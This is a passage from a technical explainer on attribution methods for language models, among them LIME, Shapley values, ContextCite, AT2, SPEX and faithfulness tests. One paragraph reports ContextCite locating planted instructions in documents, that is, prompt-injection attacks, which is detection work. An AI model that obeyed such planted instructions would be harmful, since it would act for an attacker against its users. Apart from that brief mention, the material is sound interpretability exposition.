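Another approach is to run the model on many randomly masked inputs and fit a simpler model, a surrogate, that predicts its outputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) does this with a weighted linear regression. Each masked input is a list $z$ of ones and zeros, with a one for every token that is present, and LIME chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

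$$\sum_k \pi(z_k)\Big(f(z_k) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_{k,i}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The factor $\pi$ gives more importance to inputs close to the original, and the last term pushes small weights to zero. The fitted $w_i$ are the attribution scores. The user chooses the number of runs.

With all four versions of "not bad" weighted equally and no penalty, the regression gives the Shapley values, 1.75 for "not" and −0.75 for "bad". If the full review instead has weight 1, the versions with one word masked have weight 0.5, and the fully masked version has weight 0.1, the scores become 3.1 and +0.6. The sign for "bad" therefore depends on the weighting $\pi$, which the user of LIME picks by rule of thumb. The surrogate also fits poorly, because no linear formula can pass through all four points. With equal weights, it predicts −0.125 for the full review, which the model rated +1.

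Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's estimators, is LIME with a particular choice of $\pi$. For $d$ tokens, of which $|z|$ are present,

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

For the full text and the empty text, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on those two inputs. This is why the scores add up to the full change in the model's output from the baseline.

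| Method | Inputs it runs | Baseline | Cost for $n$ tokens | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | full text, and the text without each token | a gap or mask for one token | $n+1$ runs | +4 | +1.5 |
| Gradient times input | full text only | zero embedding | 1 forward, 1 backward | +4 | +1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | points between baseline and full text | one embedding per token | e.g. 20 forward, 20 backward | +1.75 | −0.75 |
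| Shapley values | every subset of tokens | a gap or mask for any set of tokens | $2^n$ runs, or a sample | +1.75 | −0.75 |
| LIME, near inputs favoured | random subsets | a gap or mask for any set of tokens | chosen by the user | +3.1 | +0.6 |

### ContextCite

ContextCite adapts the surrogate approach to models that answer questions about long documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues wanted to find the sentences that led a model to make a statement, which are not always the ones that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, the misread sentence caused the statement even though nothing in the document supports it.

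The method works as follows. A program splits the context into $d$ sentences and draws $n$ random ablation vectors $v$, each of which keeps or deletes every sentence with probability 1/2. For each vector, the model reads the shortened context and computes the probability $f(v)$ of the original response, without generating anything new. Because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, which suits a linear formula badly, the program converts them to $g(v) = \log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$. It then fits

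$$\hat{g}(v) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the $|w_i|$ and so sets most of them to zero. The remaining weights are the scores. To explain one statement in a longer response, the program uses the probability of that statement given the response up to that point.

In one example, ContextCite used 32 ablations to score the 98 sentences of context that Llama-3-8B was given to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements. LASSO can come close if only a few weights matter, because the number of ablations it needs grows with $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of sentences that matter and $d$ is the total number of sentences. In this example, two sentences mattered. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted the results of random ablations, the points fell into four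 clusters, depending on which of the two sentences remained, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each one. For news summaries and answers to search questions, they also found that few context sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more.

They tested the method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. With 32 ablations, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity at finding sentences whose removal made the statement less likely. It also beat Kernel SHAP, especially with few ablations. Kernel SHAP gives far more weight to contexts with almost nothing or almost everything removed, which may be less informative than contexts with half removed.

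The scores also had practical uses. When Llama-3-8B was given only the top-scoring sentences, it was better at judging whether its own answers were correct, and its new answers to the same questions improved. In a test with documents that contained planted instructions, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, although for Phi-3-mini the test sets held only 20 handwritten attacks and 22 machine-optimised ones. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so that sentence explained the refusal better than the attack did.

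Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many sentences repeat the same information. For example, suppose the response has a score of 1 if at least one of $m$ copies of a fact survives and 0 otherwise. The regression weight of each copy is then $1/2^{m-1}$. Two copies get half the effect each, which seems fair and is better than leave-one-out, which would give each copy zero. Five copies get a sixteenth each, so together they account for less than a third of the effect. A user can detect such failures by setting aside a few ablations and checking whether the surrogate predicts their results.

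Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. Words depend on each other even more than sentences do, and the surrogate's predictions were less accurate when Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored words instead of sentences.

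### Learning from attention weights

ContextCite has to run 32 new ablations for every response, whereas attention weights are already computed when the model finishes writing. The simplest way to use them is to average them over all heads and layers, but the results are unreliable. In the ContextCite experiments, averaged attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but quite badly on Phi-3-mini. The comparison by Jantsch and colleagues fits this pattern, since averaged attention outscored integrated gradients 72 to 62 in reading comprehension on their Llama model.

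Averaging attention weights across heads treats all heads alike, even though they do different jobs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about a football report: how long was Neil Rackers' shortest field goal? While the model listed his three distances, one head in layer 19 attended to "27", "21" and "25" in the report, and heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words. A large attention weight also shows only that a head copied a lot from a position; the copied vector may not contain anything relevant, and later layers may not use it.

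Their method, AT2, learns which heads to trust. The score of a source $s_i$, which can be a token or a sentence, is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are the same for every text. To find them, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry took 2,000 example texts, ran 32 random ablations on each, and adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the surviving sources correlated as closely as possible with the measured effects.

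This training takes about 64,000 model runs, as many as ContextCite needs to explain 2,000 responses at 32 ablations each. After that, each explanation takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 performed about as well as a surrogate fitted to each response with many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention failed. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. However, AT2 predicts the effect of an intervention without carrying it out, so its prediction for an unusual prompt is uncertain until someone runs the ablation.

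These methods need at least the model's probabilities, so outsiders cannot use them on a closed model that returns only text. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to distinguish a model's real pairs of prompts and responses from mismatched ones. They then use it to train a second network, which picks out the prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the response. They describe their results as observational and not causal. A prompt sentence can match the response well without having influenced it.

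### Chaining scores through generated text

Suppose a document mentions a person's year of birth and the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite would probably find the source of the first sentence but not of the second, because it keeps the first sentence in place while deleting parts of the document, and the model can work out the age from that sentence alone.

This problem is much worse when models write out long reasoning before they answer. Pan and colleagues had Qwen-3 8B, an open-weight model, find several facts in a long text, either directly or with written reasoning. They then traced the answer back with a method that passes relevance backwards through the network. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the total score rose from about 80% to over 90%. The top-scoring tenth of input tokens contained 26% of the relevant ones when the model answered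 directly and less than 10% when it reasoned first. The model did take its answer from the reasoning, so the scores were not exactly wrong, but they were of little use for finding the source in the original text.

CAGE, the method of Walker and Ewetz, traces the influence back step by step. It first uses an existing attribution method to score the influence of every earlier sentence, whether from the prompt or from the model, on each generated sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each generated sentence's scores by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The results form a matrix $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is the direct influence of sentence $j$ on sentence $i$. Multiplying the numbers along a path gives the influence that travels by that path, and adding up all the paths gives the total:

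$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because text can influence only what comes after it. For example, suppose the sentence about the man's age gets 0.9 of its influence from "He was born in 1990" and 0.1 from the user's question. Suppose also that "He was born in 1990" gets 0.8 of its influence from the document and 0.2 from the question. The document has no direct influence on the stated age, but its total influence is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The question's total influence is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

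Walker and Ewetz tested chaining on school mathematics problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. They measured the fraction of relevant sentences that received a roughly equal share of the score. With Qwen 3 4B and scores from removing one sentence at a time, chaining raised this fraction from 0.19 to 0.44. It helped in 17 of 20 combinations of model and method. With integrated gradients on Llama 3 8B, the fraction was already low and fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.15. One would expect this, since chaining only multiplies the scores from the underlying method.

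The rules that keep the arithmetic stable also discard information. If CAGE started from the Shapley values for "not bad", it would set the −0.75 to zero and give all the credit to "not". The scores for each sentence must also add up to 1, so even when the model writes a sentence almost entirely from its own knowledge, CAGE divides full credit for it among the earlier sentences. Walker and Ewetz report that relaxing either rule made the results substantially worse, and they present CAGE as an abstraction, not a description of the model's computation. Multiplying along paths also assumes that influence carries over from one link to the next, which may not hold, as in the example of the hiker who ducks the boulder.

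Interventions can produce the matrix of direct influences. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) removes each unit of the prompt and the reasoning in turn and measures the change in log-probability of every later unit. Each run scores many pairs, so a question of 5 sentences with 40 steps of reasoning needs only about 45 runs. FlashTrace, a method by Pan and colleagues, reduces computation further by treating a whole span of text as a single target. It first computes scores for the answer, then uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights in a second pass that traces those tokens back to the input. It is over 130 times faster than earlier methods, but its scores measure how much of a token's vector flows into the target, which Pan and colleagues distinguish from a direct causal effect.

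In conversations, the links in the chain can be whole turns. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces a passage in a model's reply back through earlier replies that condensed or reworked the original material. In tests with four open-weight models, chained attribution found 82–94% of the true sources, compared with 11–38% for single-pass attribution.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids chaining by explaining the reasoning and the answer together. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a version with all the tokens under study masked, keeping the response fixed, and measures the difference in the log-probability of the whole response. A backward pass then divides this difference among the tokens. The pass uses the actual change in each quantity between the two runs instead of a gradient, and where two changing quantities are multiplied, it splits their joint effect equally. The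 scores can be negative, and they add up to the measured difference. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks in a test that deletes the highest-scoring tokens first.

DeltaTrace's rule again gives 1.75 and −0.75 when applied to the formula for "not bad". But the model never runs on "not" alone or "bad" alone, so only the total of 1 is measured. The division between the words comes from the decision to split their joint effect in half.

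## Interactions between tokens and the limits of one score per token

The joint effect of "not" and "bad" has a definite size. It is the score of the whole review, minus the scores of the two words alone, plus the score of the fully masked input:

$$v(\text{not bad}) - v(\text{not}) - v(\text{bad}) + v(\varnothing) = 1 + 0.5 + 3 + 0 = 4.5$$

This interaction is larger than the effect of either word alone, and no list with one score per word can represent it. If each word added its own score to a constant, the same calculation would give zero, whatever the scores were. The sizes of an additive formula's errors on the four inputs must therefore total at least 4.5, so at least one error is 1.125 or more. The equally weighted regression in the previous section predicted −0.125 where the model gave +1, and its largest error is exactly 1.125, the smallest possible.

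Interactions can also distinguish cases that have the same average effects. In the earlier refusal examples, each of two phrases has an average effect of 0.5 whether one phrase is enough for a refusal or both are required. If a refusal counts as 1 and an answer as 0, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when one phrase is enough and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when both are required.

### How many inputs there are

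With $n$ tokens, each of which a researcher can keep or mask, there are $2^n$ inputs to try. Allowing replacements multiplies the number further. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the number of prompts that differ from the original in exactly $k$ positions is $\binom{n}{k}(V-1)^k$, and the total over all $k$ is $V^n$. For a vocabulary of 50,000:

| | 20 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of tokens | 190 | 499,500 |
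| Groups of five tokens | 15,504 | $8.3 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Ways to keep or mask each token | 1,048,576 | $1.1 \times 10^{301}$ |
| Prompts of the same length | $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ | about $10^{4{,}699}$ |

At a thousand runs per second, a computer could try every mask of the 20-token prompt in about 17 minutes. The 1,000-token prompt has so many masks that nobody will ever try more than a tiny fraction of them.

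These numbers wouldn't matter if the model were additive. One run with everything masked and one run for each token alone would then determine the output for all $2^n$ masks, so 1,001 runs would be enough for the longer prompt. But if the tokens can interact in arbitrary ways, the only way to find the output for each mask is to run it, which takes all $2^n$ runs. The difficulty comes from the combination of nonlinearity and many tokens, and methods that go beyond one score per token have to assume that real models lie between these two extremes.

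### The masked model as a sum of interactions

The Möbius expansion extends the calculation for "not bad" to any number of tokens. It writes the output for a set $S$ of visible tokens as a sum over all the groups $T$ that $S$ contains:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T), \qquad m(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, v(R)$$

The coefficient $m(T)$ is the part of the output that appears only when all the tokens in $T$ are present. For the film review, the coefficients are 0 for the empty set, −0.5 for "not", −3 for "bad" and 4.5 for the pair. Shapley values divide each coefficient equally among the tokens in $T$, so "not" gets −0.5 + 2.25 = 1.75 and "bad" gets −3 + 2.25 = −0.75.

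The Fourier expansion uses a different set of building blocks:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

Each term has a fixed size, and its sign flips when the input contains an odd number of the tokens in $T$. In the example, the coefficients are −0.625 for the empty set, −0.875 for "not", 0.375 for "bad" and 1.125 for the pair. The full review contains both words, so the two single-word terms change sign and the pair's term does not, and the sum is −0.625 + 0.875 − 0.375 + 1.125 = 1.

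Fourier coefficients are harder to read than Möbius coefficients but easier to estimate. A Möbius coefficient for five tokens adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so small errors in the outputs build up, while a Fourier coefficient is an average, which reduces those errors. The squares of the Fourier coefficients, leaving out the empty set, add up to the variance of the output over all masks, so each square shows how much accuracy a formula loses by omitting that term. In "not bad", the two single words account for 0.91 of a total variance of 2.17, so the best additive formula explains 42% of the variance (its $R^2$). A formula that also includes the pair explains all of it.

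Each expansion has $2^n$ coefficients, as many as there are masks, so rewriting the model this way does not by itself reduce the number of values needed to describe it. It helps only if most coefficients are close to zero (sparsity) and the large ones belong to small groups of tokens (low degree).

### Searching for the large coefficients

Earlier methods for finding interactions listed every group up to a certain size and could handle about 20 words or sentences. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reaches about 1,000 by relying on sparsity (few interactions matter) and low degree (each interaction involves few words or sentences).

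SPEX starts with 256 masks, which it builds by combining eight random patterns in every possible way. The Fourier transform of the 256 outputs has 256 coefficients. Each is the sum of a huge number of the model's true coefficients, as if the true coefficients had fallen at random into 256 bins. If only about a hundred true coefficients are large, many bins will contain exactly one of them.

SPEX next works out which tokens that coefficient belongs to. It runs the 256 masks again with a chosen set of tokens switched from visible to masked or vice versa. The sign of $F(T)$ reverses if the set contains an odd number of the tokens in $T$, so each repetition shows whether that number is odd or even. Switching "not", for example, would reverse the signs for "not" and for the pair but leave the sign for "bad" unchanged. SPEX takes the switched sets from an error-correcting code of a kind designed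 for noisy communication channels. In the published experiments, the code could identify groups of up to five tokens, and for smaller groups it could do so even if a few of the results were wrong.

After SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the bins and continues searching, since the subtraction may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin. It uses three independent sets of bins because two coefficients that share a bin in one set will probably be apart in another. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs of the model. The number grows slowly with length, so a prompt of 20 tokens still needs 21,504. For 14 tokens or fewer, trying every mask takes fewer runs.

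Kang and colleagues tested how well the recovered formula predicted the output for 10,000 new random masks per text. They used a small sentiment classifier for film reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for questions about one or more articles. The table gives the average $R^2$.

| Task | Length | SPEX | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
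| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| Questions about several articles | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

A negative value means that the predictions were worse than always guessing the average output. The comparison puts Kernel SHAP at a disadvantage, because random masks remove about half the text and Kernel SHAP gives more weight to masks that remove very little or nearly all of it. The comparison with LIME is fairer, and SPEX's lead over LIME shrinks as the texts get longer. For the longest reviews, SPEX needed 82 coefficients on average, far fewer than the number of words.

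Some of the recovered interactions also make sense to a human reader. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods with one score per word gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX attributed the effect to their combination. For a question about 128 sentences of text, SPEX's top three-way interaction consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

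Another test used an altered trolley problem in which the trolley heads away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. SPEX found a four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model towards this answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle, which is plausible but goes beyond the masking data. They had firmer evidence for the small Llama model. Many words in the last sentence, about the muscle strain, had negative coefficients, and deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives an extra reason for the correct answer.

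The $R^2$ values measure fit on texts with about half their words missing. A random mask of a 1,000-word review almost never keeps more than 600 words, so a good fit on such masks is weak evidence of a good fit for small edits to the full review. Kang and colleagues partly addressed this by starting from the full text and masking the words that each method identified as most influential. On long texts, masking the words SPEX identified changed the output more than masking those identified by methods that give each word one score.

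Repetition violates both assumptions, just as it makes ContextCite's linear formula fail. If a document contains ten copies of a fact and the model needs only one, all 1,023 Fourier coefficients for groups of copies have the same size, slightly under 0.001, and SPEX would probably miss them. This would barely lower the $R^2$, because a random mask hides all ten copies only once in 1,024 times, even though deleting all ten would change the answer completely.

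### A cheaper search that assumes a hierarchy

Tens of thousands of runs per prompt is too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold by assuming that if a group of words, such as "never", "fails", "impress", has a large coefficient, some of the smaller groups and single words within it should too.

To check this, they ran SPEX on film reviews and captioned images until its $R^2$ exceeded 0.9, and listed the groups with the largest coefficients. For each group, they removed one member at a time and checked whether the smaller group was also on the list. On average, it was there more than 80% of the time. This measure is easy to satisfy, since removing the only member of a single-token group leaves the empty set, which is nearly always on the list. A stricter measure, which requires every subset of a group to be on the list,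 gave somewhat lower figures as the list grew longer but still supported the assumption.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. A tree that first checks whether "never" is present and then whether "fails" is present can represent both the pair and the separate words, so trees suit hierarchical functions. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without running the model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to preserve the accuracy.

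Butler and colleagues used between about 1,300 and 5,300 runs for a text of 100 sentences. ProxySPEX was on average 15–25% more accurate than a linear surrogate, whose accuracy levelled off as the number of runs grew. SPEX matched the linear surrogate's accuracy only with the larger numbers of runs. ProxySPEX works on any parts that can be switched off, and Butler and colleagues also applied it to attention heads.

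The trees did badly on an artificial function made of ten five-way interactions and no smaller ones. Negations in a sentence could produce a similar function. If each one flipped a model's output, the output would depend only on whether the number of negations was odd or even. The group of all the negations would then have a large coefficient, even though every smaller subset had a coefficient of zero.

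### Scores that fit opposite behaviours

Even where no tokens interact, a score can mislead, because it compares the input with a baseline and the user may have a different change in mind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this problem into a theorem. It covers every attribution method with two properties. A method is complete if the scores $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output for the input $x$ and the average output over the baseline $\mu$:

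$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, \mu, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets the same score as it would if the model were $f_j$ alone. Shapley values have both properties, and so do integrated gradients if the model is smooth enough.

The theorem also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to include functions that follow any behaviour of interest near $x$ and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet this requirement. Finally, the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of $x$ that the user is asking about.

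Now suppose that a user sees only the scores and must choose between two hypotheses, for instance that raising a feature slightly raises the output or that it lowers it. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any rule the user might follow,

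$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip gets 0.5 for both, and answering "raises" every time gets 1 for the first and 0 for the second. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a better trade-off than these.

A model with one feature is enough to see why. Let the input be $x = 1$ and the baseline 0, and let the user ask what happens between 0.8 and 1.2. Completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$. Here are three functions with $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$:

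- $f(x) = x$, which rises throughout.
- A line from 0 up to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$, followed by $f(x) = 2 - x$, which falls as $x$ passes 1.
- A line from 0 up to 1 at $x = 0.8$, followed by a constant 1.

All three functions get a score of 1, but near the input one rises, one falls and one stays constant. The general proof combines any behaviour near the input with any score by adjusting the function outside that neighbourhood. By linearity, other features can then be added without changing this one's score.

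Tokens are not continuous quantities, but Bilodeau and colleagues state, without writing out the proof, that the argument also applies to features with more than a few discrete values. The main point is easy to check for a single token. In the question "How do I kill a frozen process?", a complete score for "kill" with everything else held fixed is the output with "kill" minus the output with a mask. The score does not depend on the output with "terminate", so it would be the same whether the model answered or refused the question with that synonym.

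If tokens can only be kept or masked, this gap disappears when there is a single token, since its score is exactly the effect of masking it. With two tokens, interactions bring the gap back. For example, a purely additive model that gives 0 for the fully masked review, 1.75 for "not", −0.75 for "bad" and 1 for "not bad" has the same Shapley values as the original sentiment model, 1.75 for "not" and −0.75 for "bad". But masking "bad" in the full review lowers the sentiment score from 1 to −0.5 in the original model and raises it from 1 to 1.75 in the additive one.

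How much this matters in practice depends on the model and the question. The theorem covers the worst case over a large class of functions, and a single trained network may be much better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tables and three image collections. They used the scores to predict whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

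They did not test language models, where the evidence is more encouraging for some purposes. In the reading-comprehension test by Jantsch and colleagues, integrated gradients did far better than random scores, so complete and linear scores can be informative about a particular model. But that test set whole groups of embeddings to zero, which is close to the baseline comparison that such scores summarise, and it did not measure the effect of replacing a word with a synonym.

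### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. Someone who wants to know whether "terminate" would have avoided the refusal can put that word in the prompt and run the model. Leave-one-out scores are reliable about deletions for the same reason, since each is measured by deleting part of the prompt and running the model again.

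A broader question needs more runs. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether any word from a certain list, put in place of "kill", would change the response. If a share $q$ of the words would do so, the probability that $n$ random tries find at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $q$ = 5%, 59 tries are enough for a 95% chance. If no word on the list changes the response, the test never gives a false positive, as long as the output isn't randomly sampled.

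Bilodeau and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for continuous features. They assume a limit on how fast the output can change, so any large effect extends over a region that random sampling can find. They calculate that it takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to determine, with over 90% sensitivity, whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and they show that no method can do much better in the worst case. Text lacks even this guarantee, because one rare word may change the output when thousands of similar words do not.

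Direct queries therefore avoid the impossibility theorem but not the combinatorial explosion. They work well for questions about a few specified edits, but a general request for "the important words" doesn't define which edits to try. A single list of scores was attractive because it seemed to answer such requests.

### Rankings across retrained models

Another theorem concerns the order of the scores instead of their values. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider features that are strongly correlated in the training data, such as a person's income and debt-to-income ratio in a set of loan applications. They would like a ranking of features to have three properties:

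- It is faithful if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's importance score for $j$ is higher.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair. (This has nothing to do with the scores adding up to a total.)

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of correlated features, one possible model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. Suppose one model relies more on income and another on the debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say income above the debt ratio. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for the second model, so it is not faithful to that model. They verified the result in the proof-checking language Lean.

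The disagreement between models is common in practice. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on data about breast tumours with different random seeds. Two measures of cell size, which had a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in the ranking in 48% of comparisons between models. They recommend averaging the scores over 25 or more models and reporting a tie when two features cannot be separated. They also misread Bilodeau and colleagues' result as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both.

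The theorem does not rule out a ranking for one fixed language model, because stability is a requirement on how a ranking behaves across models, and any ranking meets it when there is only one model. Caraker and colleagues list a procedure that always yields the same model as one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, and they distinguish between explaining a particular model and explaining what a class of models tends to learn. Their importance scores are also averages over a data set, whereas the question here is why one prompt led to one output.

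Researchers can test which words a trained model relies on even if those words were correlated in its training data. For example, "terms" and "conditions" often appear together, so two training runs might produce models that rely on different words. A researcher with one of these models can write one prompt with only "terms" and another with only "conditions", then compare the outputs.

One of Caraker and colleagues' control experiments indicates how much instability remains when the model is fixed. They trained 20 small neural networks on the tumour data and estimated the features' Shapley values with Kernel SHAP. Of the 435 pairs of features, 87% were unstable, meaning that they changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons between networks. When the researchers kept a single network and redrew only the random background sample that serves as the baseline, 11% of pairs were unstable,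 and a larger sample reduced this to 4%. Most of the instability therefore came from retraining. Estimating Shapley values with Kernel SHAP is far easier for 30 features than for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, so the remaining noise could be much greater for a language model.

Different definitions of importance can also produce conflicting rankings within one model, as necessity and sufficiency did in the experiments by Pawar and colleagues. The measurements alone show that no single ranking can be faithful to both orders. The theorem about retraining becomes relevant when someone extends a finding about one model to others, for example by assuming that the words that mattered most to a chatbot will still matter most after its developer retrains it.

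## Testing whether token scores are right

When two attribution methods disagree about a prompt, nobody has a list of the true causes of the output to check them against. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from BERT, an early Google language model that the researchers trained to classify film reviews. In one review, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two others gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling score. A developer could not have told from these scores whether the model judged films by the names in the reviews.

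Human judgement cannot replace the missing list, because a reader can tell whether the highlighted words would justify the output but not whether the model used them. Agreement between methods doesn't show that the scores are right either, because the methods can share an error. An older check on image classifiers replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. If the scores stay the same, they cannot reflect what the model learned, but scores that change may still be wrong.

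Most tests therefore rely on a substitute, stated in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023): if tokens are important, masking them should harm the model's performance more than masking random tokens does.

### Removing the highest-scoring tokens

Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for the full text, such as the probability of its original answer, and let $R_k$ be the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. Two common measures are

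$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k = f(x) - f(x \setminus R_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency}_k = f(x) - f(R_k)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the top tokens, and sufficiency is the drop after removing all the others, so a good method should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Some papers use the opposite convention. Rezaee and colleagues, for example, measure how well the model's new text supports the original sentence, so in their tests a good method has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness.

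A deletion curve shows $f(x \setminus R_k)$ as $k$ rises from zero to the whole text. For the sentiment scores of the review "not bad", the two possible rankings give these curves:

| Removed first | Full text | One word removed | Both removed | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 1 | −3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| "bad" | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.25 |

The ranking with "not" first does better on this test because its average drop is larger. Leave-one-out scores (4 for "not" and 1.5 for "bad") and Shapley values (1.75 and −0.75) both give this ranking, so they do equally well. The curve depends only on the order of the tokens, so it cannot show whether the score for "bad" should be +1.5 or −0.75.

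An insertion curve starts from the fully masked text and restores the tokens from highest score to lowest, so it should rise early if the scores are right. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) still uses deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare methods on six language models.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) objects that comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all the selected tokens as equally important. Soft perturbation uses the sizes of the scores as well. It treats each score $s_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. To test sufficiency, a program keeps token $i$'s embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. To test comprehensiveness, it keeps the embedding with probability $1 - s_i$. It then measures how far the probabilities of the next token have moved, using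 the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \Big[ \sum_w \big(\sqrt{p_w} - \sqrt{q_w}\big)^2 \Big]^{1/2}$$

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ are the distances in the two tests, and $\Delta_0$ is the distance after setting every embedding to zero, then

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\, \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

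Higher is better for both.

### Damaged text

A large drop after masking may mean that the masked tokens were important, or only that the model works badly on text with many masked tokens. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar saw the second effect in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They trained it for classification on ordinary text, then masked every token in the test inputs. RoBERTa did worse on these inputs than it would have by always guessing the most common answer.

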